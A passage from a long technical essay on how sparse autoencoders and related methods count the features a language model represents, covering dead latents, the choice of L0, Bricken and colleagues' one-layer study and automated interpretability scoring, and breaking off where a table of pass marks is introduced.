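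Matryoshka SAEs address a fault that gets worse as the dictionary grows. Representing a comma with one "comma" latent is sparser than using both a "comma" latent and a "punctuation mark" latent, so large dictionaries tend to break up general latents or leave gaps in them. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the vector on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to m, and the loss sums their reconstruction errors, so the early latents have to stay general. On Gemma 2 2B, this lowered explained variance by about two percentage points.

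The nesting in a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder is the researcher's assumption about how features are organised. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that the autoencoder learns the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Choosing L0

Most papers treat the choice of L0, the number of active latents, as a trade-off between better reconstruction with more latents and easier interpretation with fewer. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a wrong L0 can also make the SAE learn wrong directions.

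An example with two features, A and B, shows why. Each has a value of 1 when active. Suppose B is present on 80% of the tokens where A is, but the SAE may use only A's latent. If that latent represents A alone, the missing B causes an average squared error of 0.8. If it represents A plus 0.8 of B, the error falls to 0.16. Training will therefore favour the mixed latent, even though A and B are separate features.

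Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on synthetic activations with known features. Their smallest experiment had five features, with two active on average and one correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four features each came to include some of the fifth, or a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative.

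A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. Superposition did not cause this result, because the features in these experiments were all at right angles to each other. This matters for counting because a dictionary can have exactly one latent per feature and still have every direction wrong.

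Too high an L0 also mixed features, but many latents remained correct and the problem was easier to undo. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 found the right features, whereas those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions as a guide. This overlap is larger when latents mix the same features, and in the synthetic data it was lowest at the true L0. On one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Latents were also most useful for simple classification tasks at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests that their latents mix features.

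The evidence from real models is less direct, since there are no known directions to compare with. For Gemma, the overlap barely changed over a wide range of L0, so the method is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. There may not be a single best value. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

### Dead latents and the density histogram

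With a ReLU, a latent that is never active receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so a latent that stops activating during training tends to stay inactive. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents were dead when no steps were taken to prevent it. In an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

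Bricken and colleagues revive dead latents by resampling. At four points in training, they look for latents that have not been active for 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors. They point each one at an input that the SAE rebuilds badly, chosen with probability proportional to the square of the loss. They keep the new encoder weights small so that the latent is only weakly active at first and doesn't disrupt the others. Gao and colleagues instead initialize the encoder with the decoder's directions and add a loss term that trains dead latents to rebuild the error left by the live ones. Only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 were dead.

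Resampling can revive dead latents, but a live latent isn't necessarily meaningful. A quick check is to plot a histogram of density, the fraction of tokens on which each latent is active. One of Bricken and colleagues' runs had a cluster around one token in 100,000 and another around one in 10 million. Across their runs, almost all latents in the denser cluster were interpretable, while almost none in the ultralow-density cluster were. They consider the ultralow-density cluster an artefact of SAE training.

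Neel Nanda's replication of the original study shows how badly such a cluster can distort a feature count. None of the latents in his SAE were dead, but more than half belonged to an ultralow cluster, and nearly all of those had the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of the cluster was active. The same direction appeared again with other random seeds, and he could not work out what it meant.

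The number of live latents also depends on how much text the researcher checks. A latent that is active on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of never activating in a 10-million-token sample, in which case it would count as dead. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also have a few latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be less interpretable.

### Decomposing the computation or the weights

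An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, while a transcoder describes what an MLP layer does by predicting the layer's output from its input through a sparse set of latents. Each latent has one direction in the input and another in the output, so counting latents means counting steps of a computation. These steps can be very fine-grained. For example, Shi and colleagues describe a model doing addition in which each possible sum had its own latent.

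Some transcoders let a latent write to several later layers at once. In one example, a chain of seven latents had repeated the same information from layer to layer, and a transcoder of this kind replaced them with latents at the first layer only. The count can therefore fall without any change in what the network represents.

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction and write another. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns. For every token, a separate network estimates which pieces matter. Training requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or wholly removed, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

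They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, allowing 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 were alive, and an average token needed 205. They then repeated the training with half, twice and four times as many pieces. Under a stricter test, which counted a piece as alive only if it was active at least once per million tokens, the number alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 every time. By contrast, the number of live latents in their transcoders grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

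Their explanation is that when a method splits one mechanism into many narrow pieces, the splitting can be detected from the output. Pieces that supposedly don't matter on a token may be left switched on, and if they are fragments of the mechanism in use, they distort the output.

Unusually, the count here did not follow the capacity the researchers had allotted, and they report the same pattern in every other model they tried. The count may still depend on how heavily training penalises using many pieces. The pieces also only partly met the requirement about removal. The altered model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.8 when the researchers searched for harmful combinations for 20 steps, but by 40 when they searched for 320. Keeping only the pieces that mattered gave a model about as good as the original had been after 12% of its training. The pieces are parts of weight matrices,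 so the model may need several to compute a single feature and several more to use it.

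## A worked count: one layer of 512 neurons

The best-known count of features in a trained network comes from Bricken and colleagues, who decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into thousands of latents. Their network is small, so readers can follow the count from the size of the dictionary down to the number of latents that somebody checked.

### The model and its dictionaries

The model is a transformer with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer. The MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons, and the residual stream has 128 dimensions. The researchers trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text.

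The researchers chose a single layer partly because a small model probably has fewer features than a large one, so a dictionary they had the compute to train might cover a larger share of them. They could also train the model for much longer than usual, which they hoped would make its representations cleaner. Because very little happens between the MLP layer and the output, each latent has a nearly linear effect on the logits, the model's scores for every possible next token before they are converted into probabilities. The researchers could therefore calculate directly which tokens a latent makes more likely. They acknowledged that this simplicity might make their results less likely to hold in deeper models.

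The MLP layer writes its 512 activations into the stream through a matrix with only 128 rows, so at least 384 independent directions in activation space have no effect on the output. The SAE still learns to reconstruct all 512 dimensions, so a count of its latents may include some that describe patterns the rest of the model cannot use.

Bricken and colleagues published the latents from 90 dictionaries. In one series of six, they increased the dictionary size up to 131,072 latents while keeping the sparsity penalty the same. They mostly analyzed the dictionary with 4,096 latents.

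### From 4,096 latents to 3,636

On a sample of 100 million tokens, 168 of the 4,096 latents never activated. Another 292 belonged to the ultralow-density cluster, which means that they activated on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups, which leaves:

4,096 − 168 − 292 = 3,636

This is 7.1 latents per neuron. In their short summary on Anthropic's website, Bricken and colleagues instead mention more than 4,000 features. That figure covers the whole dictionary, including the 460 latents they excluded.

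The layer has 512 neurons, which is about 14% of the 3,636 remaining latents. The claim that the layer represents more features than it has neurons therefore fails only if fewer than about 14% of those latents are both interpretable and distinct from one another. If all of them were interpretable, each feature would have to take up more than seven latents on average for the claim to fail. If only half were interpretable, each feature would have to take up more than about three and a half.

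### Human scores

Adam Jermyn, one of the study's authors, scored a random sample of latents and neurons blind. For each one, he formed an interpretation from the tokens that activated it and the output tokens that it made more likely. He awarded up to three points for his confidence in the interpretation, five for how well the activating tokens fitted it, three for how well the output tokens fitted it, and three for how specific it was. He added a point if the output tokens that didn't fit had clearly weaker effects than those that did. The maximum was still 14, because the extra point wasn't available when all the output tokens fitted.

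Many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing when a researcher checks only their strongest activations. To avoid this mistake, the researchers divided the range of each latent and neuron, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and scored the intervals separately. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, about two and a half each.

The median interval scored 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The researchers considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

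At least half of the latents' intervals therefore scored 12 or more. If half of the 3,636 latents were that interpretable, there would be about 1,800 of them, or 3.5 per neuron. This estimate is rough because an interval is only part of a latent's range. But it could be much too high and the answer would still hold, since only about 14% of the latents need to be interpretable for them to outnumber the neurons. I am more concerned that one person did all the scoring and had also helped write the scoring rules, because we can't tell from his scores how far a second person would agree.

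Latents were also less consistent when weakly active. Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), which includes the study, reports that many latents fitted their interpretation over their whole range, while others fitted it only over the top 60% and quickly became harder to interpret below that. Most activations are weak and so fall in the less interpretable part, although the strong ones account for most of a latent's effect on the output. One possible cause is a slight angle between the latent's direction and the feature's. Such a latent would still be evidence that the feature exists, but a poor measure of the feature's value.

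### Automated scores

One person cannot score thousands of latents, so the researchers also used Anthropic's language model Claude. For each latent, they showed Claude 49 short pieces of text with the activations marked and asked for a brief explanation. In a new conversation, Claude received only the explanation and predicted the latent's activation on each token of 60 other pieces. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and true activations.

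Twenty of the 60 pieces contained the tokens that most activate the latent, but in other contexts. An explanation such as "the word 'the'" would therefore score badly for a latent that activates on "the" only in writing about machine learning.

Latents scored significantly better than neurons, but the test pieces contained far more activations than ordinary text does. When the researchers reweighted the pieces to match ordinary text, many latents scored close to zero. Nearly all the weight then fell on random text, where a latent is almost never active and even a few false predictions greatly lower the score. The higher scores therefore show that the explanations capture what distinguishes a latent's activations, but not that Claude could use them to find those activations in ordinary text.

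Claude also used the same explanations to judge which output tokens a latent would make more likely. Half of the candidate tokens were ones the latent strongly promoted and half were random, so guessing would give 50%. Claude averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, the scores it would get if it knew the answer for 48% and 16% of the tokens, respectively, and guessed the rest.

This is better evidence about the model than the activation scores, because the SAE never had access to the output during training. Activation scores can be high even for a network that has learned nothing. *Towards Monosemanticity* includes a control with shuffled weights whose latents had a higher median score, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) concludes that such aggregate scores are often not enough to identify learned computation.

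### How much of the layer's work the latents recover

A dictionary could consist of interpretable latents and still leave out most of what the layer does. To check this, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the model's loss. They compared the result with the loss when all the activations were zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

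Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and setting the activations to zero raises it to 4.0. A reconstruction with a loss of 3.21 then recovers 79% of the increase, the same share as the main dictionary. The dictionary with 131,072 latents, which is 32 times larger, recovered 94.5%.

These percentages probably overstate how much the dictionaries capture. Setting every activation to zero may damage the model unusually badly, which would make any reconstruction look good by comparison. In informal experiments, the researchers reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer. They also expect a long tail of features, with each further percentage point requiring more latents than the last.

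Loss recovered can't be converted into a number of features either. A dictionary with one latent per neuron could copy the layer's activations exactly, because they are never negative. It would recover 100% of the loss, but its latents would be as polysemantic as the neurons. The 79% is useful because it comes from a sparse dictionary whose latents scored well on the interpretability tests, but it includes the contribution of every active latent, interpretable or not.

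### The Arabic-script latent

The researchers examined four latents in detail. They chose latents that respond to text a simple program can recognise, so these four are not typical. One responds to Arabic script, which is used for Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and other languages.

Each token was scored by how much more likely the text would be in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, over 600 times its usual share. The proportion rose with the strength of the activation, from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its value was above 5.

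Bricken gives three possible reasons for the weak activations on other text. The test may be wrong, because it doesn't count spaces and punctuation inside an Arabic passage as Arabic. The model may not identify the script reliably, since it has only one layer and many Arabic characters are split into two tokens. Or the dictionary may be too small to include all of the layer's features, and the missing ones would appear as weak activity in many other latents.

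The latent also fails to activate on some Arabic text. In the examples the researchers looked at, it did not activate on the prefix "al-" ("the") five times, and another latent was active in exactly those places. When a character is split into two tokens, the main latent usually responds to the last one, and a third latent responds to the first. Despite these gaps, the correlation between the main latent and the test for Arabic script was 0.74 over 40 million tokens.

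Three experiments connected the latent to the model's output:

- The researchers multiplied the latent's direction by the matrices that lead to the output. The tokens it promoted most were Arabic characters and pieces of them.
- They subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations throughout a passage. The model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens and better only at predicting punctuation that other scripts share.
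- They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at the highest value they had observed. The model produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count.

A researcher who looked only at neurons would almost certainly have missed this feature. Among the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons, Arabic script appeared once. The latent's direction is spread across many neurons, 27 of which have an absolute weight of at least 0.1, and the three largest weights are negative. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

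The same neuron is also the best match for a separate latent that responds to Hebrew. Sharing neurons between languages makes sense under superposition, because a passage is rarely in two of them at once and so they seldom interfere. Here are the four latents side by side:

| Text | Correlation with the test | Latents for this text | What the most similar neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | At least 4 | Several non-English languages |
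| Hebrew script | 0.55 | At least 2 | The same mixture (it is the same neuron) |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 1 | Mostly text other than DNA |
| Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits | 0.38 | 3 | Base64, code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses |

The low correlation for base64 is mostly a problem with the test, which also accepts hexadecimal strings. Those have their own latent.

The table also shows that the count depends on which latents are treated as distinct features. Four kinds of text have at least ten latents between them. The latents for Arabic script respond to different tokens, and the first half of a split character calls for a different prediction from the second half. Grouping these latents into one feature would be convenient for people but would discard distinctions that the model makes. If every subject had as many latents as Arabic script and counted as one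 feature, the 3,636 latents would represent about 900 features. If only half of those latents were interpretable, the total would fall below 512, the number of neurons.

Whether the main Arabic latent counts as "monosemantic" (having a single meaning) also depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several criteria, including having a short description, reliably detecting a concept, and being impossible to split into smaller parts. The Arabic latent has a short description but does not reliably detect every Arabic token.

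### What the latents respond to

Many latents respond to a context, such as DNA or legal language, regardless of the token. Many others respond to a token in a context, such as "the" in mathematical writing or an opening angle bracket in HTML. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents respond mainly to "the", each in different contexts.

Some latents respond to short sequences. One predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". In the larger dictionaries, a chain of latents responds to successive pieces of the phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appears in many software licences. Each latent makes the model more likely to predict the next piece, which then activates the next latent. The model seems to have memorised the wording.

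Latents can also form loops through the text the model generates. To write a name such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, for example, the model alternates between a latent active on the capitalised words and one active on the underscores.

In this model, every latent can be described by what it promotes as well as by what activates it. The latent for "the" in mathematics promotes words such as "denominator". It also responds to "special" and "this", which, like "the", come before mathematical nouns. "Predicts a mathematical noun phrase" is therefore a better description than "the word 'the' in mathematics", which makes the responses to "special" and "this" look like mistakes.

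Other latents represent places. Where the grammar allows a place name, the latents for Australia, Canada and Africa promote locations in those regions. The researchers found a few latents for particular people, but only in narrow contexts, and none that clearly represented emotions.

### Are tokens in context separate features?

Bricken and colleagues did not expect to find so many latents for "the". A model could use fewer features by having one for "the" and another for physics, and activating both when "the" appears in a physics paper. They considered both that the model itself may represent the combinations and that the SAE may create them from separate features.

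The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" along perpendicular directions, and both have a value of 1 on some token. Two separate latents can reconstruct the activation vector with values of 1 and 1 and a penalty of 2λ, while a single latent halfway between them can do so with a value of √2 and a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined latent if the dictionary has room for it. Ten words in ten contexts would take 100 combined latents instead of 20 separate ones, making the count five times larger without any change in the model.

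The opposing argument is that the combinations help the model predict. If "the" and "physics" were separate features, each would add a fixed amount to a token's logit. The model could promote words that follow "the" and words that occur in physics, but it could not give an extra boost to words that are especially likely when both conditions hold. A feature for the combination can provide that boost.

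The location of these latents in the MLP layer strengthens this argument. The current token and the context that attention supplies can both affect the output directly through the residual stream, without the MLP layer. The MLP layer can add a response to the combination of the two. Bricken and colleagues reason similarly that latents responding to every occurrence of a single token seem a waste of MLP neurons, because the model could make the same predictions without them.

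Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern in a different model. Their SAE had separate latents for apostrophes in different contexts, such as "we'll" and "don't". So the pattern is not limited to one small transformer, but their SAE also had a sparsity penalty, so their result fits either explanation.

The geometry of the latents could help decide between them. Ten words and ten contexts give 100 combined directions, which span at most 19 dimensions if each is a word's direction plus a context's direction, but could span up to 100 if the model computes the combinations separately. Bricken and colleagues think the model represents combinations to some extent, but they leave open how many of the latents this applies to.

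### An independent replication

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comments appear with the study, trained an SAE on another one-layer language model. Its neurons used GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. He found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable and concluded that the core results seemed to replicate. This supports the method, but he didn't score a large sample of latents, so it doesn't provide a second count of interpretable features.

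He did find that most latents, like the Arabic one, were spread across many neurons. A single neuron could largely account for the direction of only 4% of his latents, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The other 92% were spread more widely.

The ultralow cluster made up more than half of Nanda's dictionary, compared with 7% of the main dictionary in the original study by Bricken and colleagues. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Nanda's cutoff was one token in 10,000 and the original cutoff was one in a million. Many of the latents that Bricken and colleagues kept would fall below Nanda's cutoff. Nanda also trained another SAE that could not use the cluster's shared encoder direction, but it formed a new cluster around a different direction.

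Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offers an explanation. Some of the model's neurons are weakly active on nearly all text, and the latents in the cluster put almost all of their encoder weight on these neurons. Because the input from these neurons is nearly constant, it can act as an additional negative bias. A latent without a useful direction increases the loss when it activates, so training pushes it to activate less. Many failed latents therefore end up with the same encoder direction, while their decoder directions look random.

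This also explains why Nanda found the same direction again with a different random seed. The weakly active neurons are a real property of the model, but the latents that point at them do not represent a feature of the text, so it was reasonable to exclude those latents from the count.

### The claim of tens of thousands of features

The study's summary of results, as Bricken reprints it, makes the much larger claim that 512 neurons can represent "tens of thousands of features". The researchers based this on the larger dictionaries, in which they kept finding new latents, including rarer ones. Many examples from those dictionaries are easy to interpret, such as the ones for Australia and "COVID-19".

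But individual examples cannot show what share of a dictionary is interpretable. The published automated scores cover only the neurons, the dictionaries with 512 and 4,096 latents, and the control with shuffled weights. The human scores don't cover the larger dictionaries either, so there are no scores for any dictionary that could support the claim. Even the dictionary with 16,384 latents is too small to contain 20,000 features.

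The larger dictionaries also have many more failed latents. According to Anthropic, most latents in the very wide dictionaries fell into the ultralow-density cluster and were not obviously interpretable. If just over half of the 131,072 latents failed this way, about 65,000 would remain, and at least 31% of those would have to be interpretable and distinct to reach 20,000 features. If 90% failed, only about 13,000 would remain, too few for the claim to hold even if every one were a distinct feature.

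The rise to 94.5% in loss recovered shows that the additional latents captured something useful, but not how many separate features they represent. The latents for "the" are especially hard to count as features, because combinations of words and contexts become more common as dictionaries grow.

Researchers could test the claim further with little work by scoring 200 randomly chosen latents from outside the ultralow-density cluster. This would estimate the interpretable share to within about seven percentage points. They would then need to check how many of the interpretable latents were distinct.

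## Deciding which dictionary entries are interpretable

Whether a latent counts as interpretable depends on which texts its judge sees, what the judge has to predict, and how good the prediction has to be. For large dictionaries, the judge is usually a language model.

### From activating text to a score

Bricken and colleagues' scoring with Claude was a version of a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Cunningham and colleagues also applied the method to latents, using 50,000 64-token fragments of web text and rescaling activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 described each latent from five of the 20 fragments that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations on ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at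 random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Researchers call this simulation, because the second model imitates the latent. The score can be fairly high even when the model makes large errors. Suppose a latent has values of 10 and 8 on two of eight tokens and 0 on the others. If the model predicts every value correctly except the 8, for which it predicts 0, the score is still 0.75.

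Some latents never get a description. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any latent that was active in fewer than 20 fragments. The fragments held 3.2 million tokens in total, so a latent active less than about once in 160,000 tokens would usually be excluded, whatever it represented. The number of latents that activate at all also depends on the text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) worked with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. On 10 million tokens of one web dataset, an average of 15% of the latents in each layer never activated, compared with only 1% on text closer to the SAEs' training data. The difference is about 18,000 latents per layer.

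### The Pythia study

Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with four other sets of directions in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model: the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components (perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most) and independent components (directions along which the distribution of activations is furthest from a bell curve). They scored 150 directions of each kind. Their dictionaries had twice as many latents as the stream has dimensions.

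In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than all four alternatives. By layer 4, independent components did about as well, and in the last layer the latents had almost no advantage. The stream's coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, which makes sense if the coordinates are arbitrary.

The advantage was in the average, and many individual scores were low. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, which the researchers listed without selecting them, had these scores:

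| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |

The study found similar average scores for dictionaries from half to eight times the width of the residual stream. A high average is therefore not evidence of superposition, since a dictionary with fewer latents than dimensions can have one too. The study did not count how many latents scored above a given threshold.

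The results for MLP layers were weaker. Many latents died, and in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to score, leaving fewer scorable latents than neurons. These dictionaries therefore could not have shown that the layer represents more features than it has neurons.

Paulo and colleagues later found that latents in larger models also scored significantly higher than neurons, even when they considered only the most active neurons on each token. However, scores did not decline with depth. They were lower in the first few layers and then stayed about level. The decline in Pythia may therefore be specific to that model or to the early methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggested at the time that latents in late layers might be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given.

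### Simulation and cheaper tests

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with simpler yes-or-no questions. In detection, the model reads a description and a passage and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the model reads the description and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Another test, which takes even less compute, uses a small model to turn the description and the passage into vectors, called embeddings, and measures how similar they are.

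The researchers estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each, with the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the judge for all but the embedding test. They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text:

| Test | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
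| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation, so they can cover many more passages, including ones where the latent is weakly active or inactive. Researchers usually run simulation on only a few passages, most or all of which activate the latent, so it has little chance of catching a description that also fits text where the latent is inactive.

Each test misses a different kind of error, though. For example, the one-layer model has a latent for "the" in mathematical writing. The description "mathematical writing" would do well on detection even though it doesn't identify the token, and "the word 'the'" would do well on fuzzing even though it omits the context. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

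All of these tests judge a latent by the text that activates it. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. To find such cases, researchers changed a latent's value while the model was writing and measured how much the resulting text helped in guessing the latent's description. Many latents with low fuzzing scores had effects that could be described well. A count based only on activating text will therefore miss some latents that have a clear meaning.

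Latents can also be judged without written descriptions. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed a judge five passages, four that activate a latent and one that does not, and asked for the odd one out. They consider a latent interpretable if a person can intuitively tell where it will be active, even if nobody can put the pattern into a sentence. They tested 56 latents from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, and served as the human judges themselves. Their average accuracy was 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents similarly, with a correlation of 0.85, but usually gave them lower scores. This is good evidence that a language model can stand in for a person on this task, although both could share the same mistakes.

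### Strong activations, broad descriptions and missed examples

As in the one-layer study, the latents in the intruder test were clearer when strongly active. People were 78% accurate on passages from the top of a latent's activation range, compared with 65% overall. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on only the strongest examples were short and specific but often failed on weaker activations, while descriptions based on the whole range covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful. If the descriptions are also tested on only the strongest examples, the narrower one will score better.

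When Cunningham and colleagues rescored their latents on random fragments alone, the scores fell significantly but were still higher than those of the alternatives. Each test used only 640 tokens, so a random sample will probably contain no strong activations of a rare latent. The low scores therefore reflect the small sample as well as faults in the descriptions.

A description can also fit every activation and still be too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". The usual test uses five strongly activating texts and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the random texts will reveal the mistake. Otherwise, the description can get a perfect score even though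 it is wrong about one of the two years.

The researchers then checked 300 real descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, all of which had scored at least 0.8. OpenAI, which produced the descriptions, had reported scores this high for over 1,000 of the model's neurons. For each description, they had a language model write sentences that fitted it, and they also collected sentences that activated the neuron. Neurons activated on only 64% of the words or phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the words or phrases that activated them fitted the descriptions. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these high-scoring descriptions, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new measure of accuracy, so a higher score did not indicate a more accurate description.

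Those results are for neurons, and latents may do better. But the test used for early latents had the same design and number of texts. One remedy is to use harder counterexamples. In the human evaluation for *SAEExplainer* (2026), a method for training models to describe latents, people had to distinguish a text that activated the latent from one with a similar meaning that did not activate it at all.

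A latent may also miss many examples of the concept that its description correctly names. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by asking a language model to write ten texts similar to 15 that activate a latent. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less.

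Poorly written test texts do not explain these failures. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

Requiring a sensitivity above 0.5 would remove only 6% of the high-scoring latents, so low sensitivity seems much less common than overly broad descriptions were for neurons. But Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of their original 10,000 latents. The sensitivity of the rest is unknown because they were too rare or did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Low sensitivity can also inflate a feature count, because partial latents like those for Arabic script can each pass the interpretability test separately.

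### How reliable the benchmarks are

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that it was used to evaluate more than 200 dictionaries on eight measures, and that the measures ranked the SAE designs differently. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the SAEBench tests.

Automated interpretability scores were quite repeatable. Five runs on the same SAE with different random samples averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. If two SAEs are each tested once, a difference in score below 0.016 is too small to trust.

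A repeatable test may still measure the wrong thing. Chanin took a trained SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. The SAE could no longer reconstruct anything sensible, but its interpretability score stayed at 0.790. The score depends only on when a latent is active, so a high score isn't evidence that the latent's decoder direction is one the network uses, which is what a feature is under the additive model.

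Two other tests, which remove the latents most closely associated with a property and measure the effect on classifiers, failed more seriously. At some settings, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. On synthetic data with known features, one of the two tests ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable test used 113 datasets to measure how well a few latents could classify text, but even it separated variants of the same design poorly.

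Automated interpretability could not be checked against known features, because those features were synthetic and had no meaning in words. Models trained on board games allow a partial check, since the state of the board is known. According to Shi and colleagues, the best dictionaries for a chess model scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single latents identify properties of the board, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. The network thus represented many properties that no single latent identified well, and this gap would not have been detectable from interpretability scores for the existing latents.

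Interpretability measures disagree for image models as well as language models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the standard measures for SAEs on image models do not correlate with one another. The choice of measure can therefore change which latents are counted.

### Judging latents by the network's weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) judge latents without example texts. For each latent, they list the tokens that its decoder direction promotes, as Bricken and colleagues did for the Arabic-script latent. They also compare its encoder direction with the vectors for input tokens to find which tokens should activate the latent.

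A latent passes if its list of tokens meets three conditions: the top ten tokens have similar spellings, the model represents them with similar vectors, and the latent's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. A latent that promotes "perfect", "Perfect" and "perfection" would be likely to pass. Judged by the tokens they promote, an average of 24% of latents passed in one Gemma 2 model and 26% in another. The share was highest in the early and late layers.

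Liu and Deng checked the latents that passed by setting them to zero while the model was running. In 88 to 100% of pairs, zeroing a latent that passed changed the score of that latent's top token more than zeroing a comparable latent that had failed did. This result is stronger evidence that the network uses a latent than a good description of the text that activates it would be.

But the researchers set each of the three cutoffs at the median for one layer, so half of that layer's latents had to fail each condition. They found no natural gap in the scores where a cutoff would belong. The pass rates therefore don't estimate how many latents are meaningful. A language model's ratings agreed well with the classification, but they measured whether the tokens each latent promotes form a coherent group. A latent for legal writing might be meaningful without promoting such a group.

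Many latents also have a role that a list of tokens would miss. Some affect which earlier tokens the next attention layer attends to. When one of these was removed, the attention pattern it was expected to affect typically changed at least nine times as much as when a comparable latent was removed. These latents do something specific, but it may not correspond to a concept that a person would recognise in the text.

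### Where to set the pass mark

The five Pythia latents in the table above show how much the pass mark matters. Suppose a dictionary has 1,024 latents for a stream of 512 dimensions, and their scores are distributed like those five:

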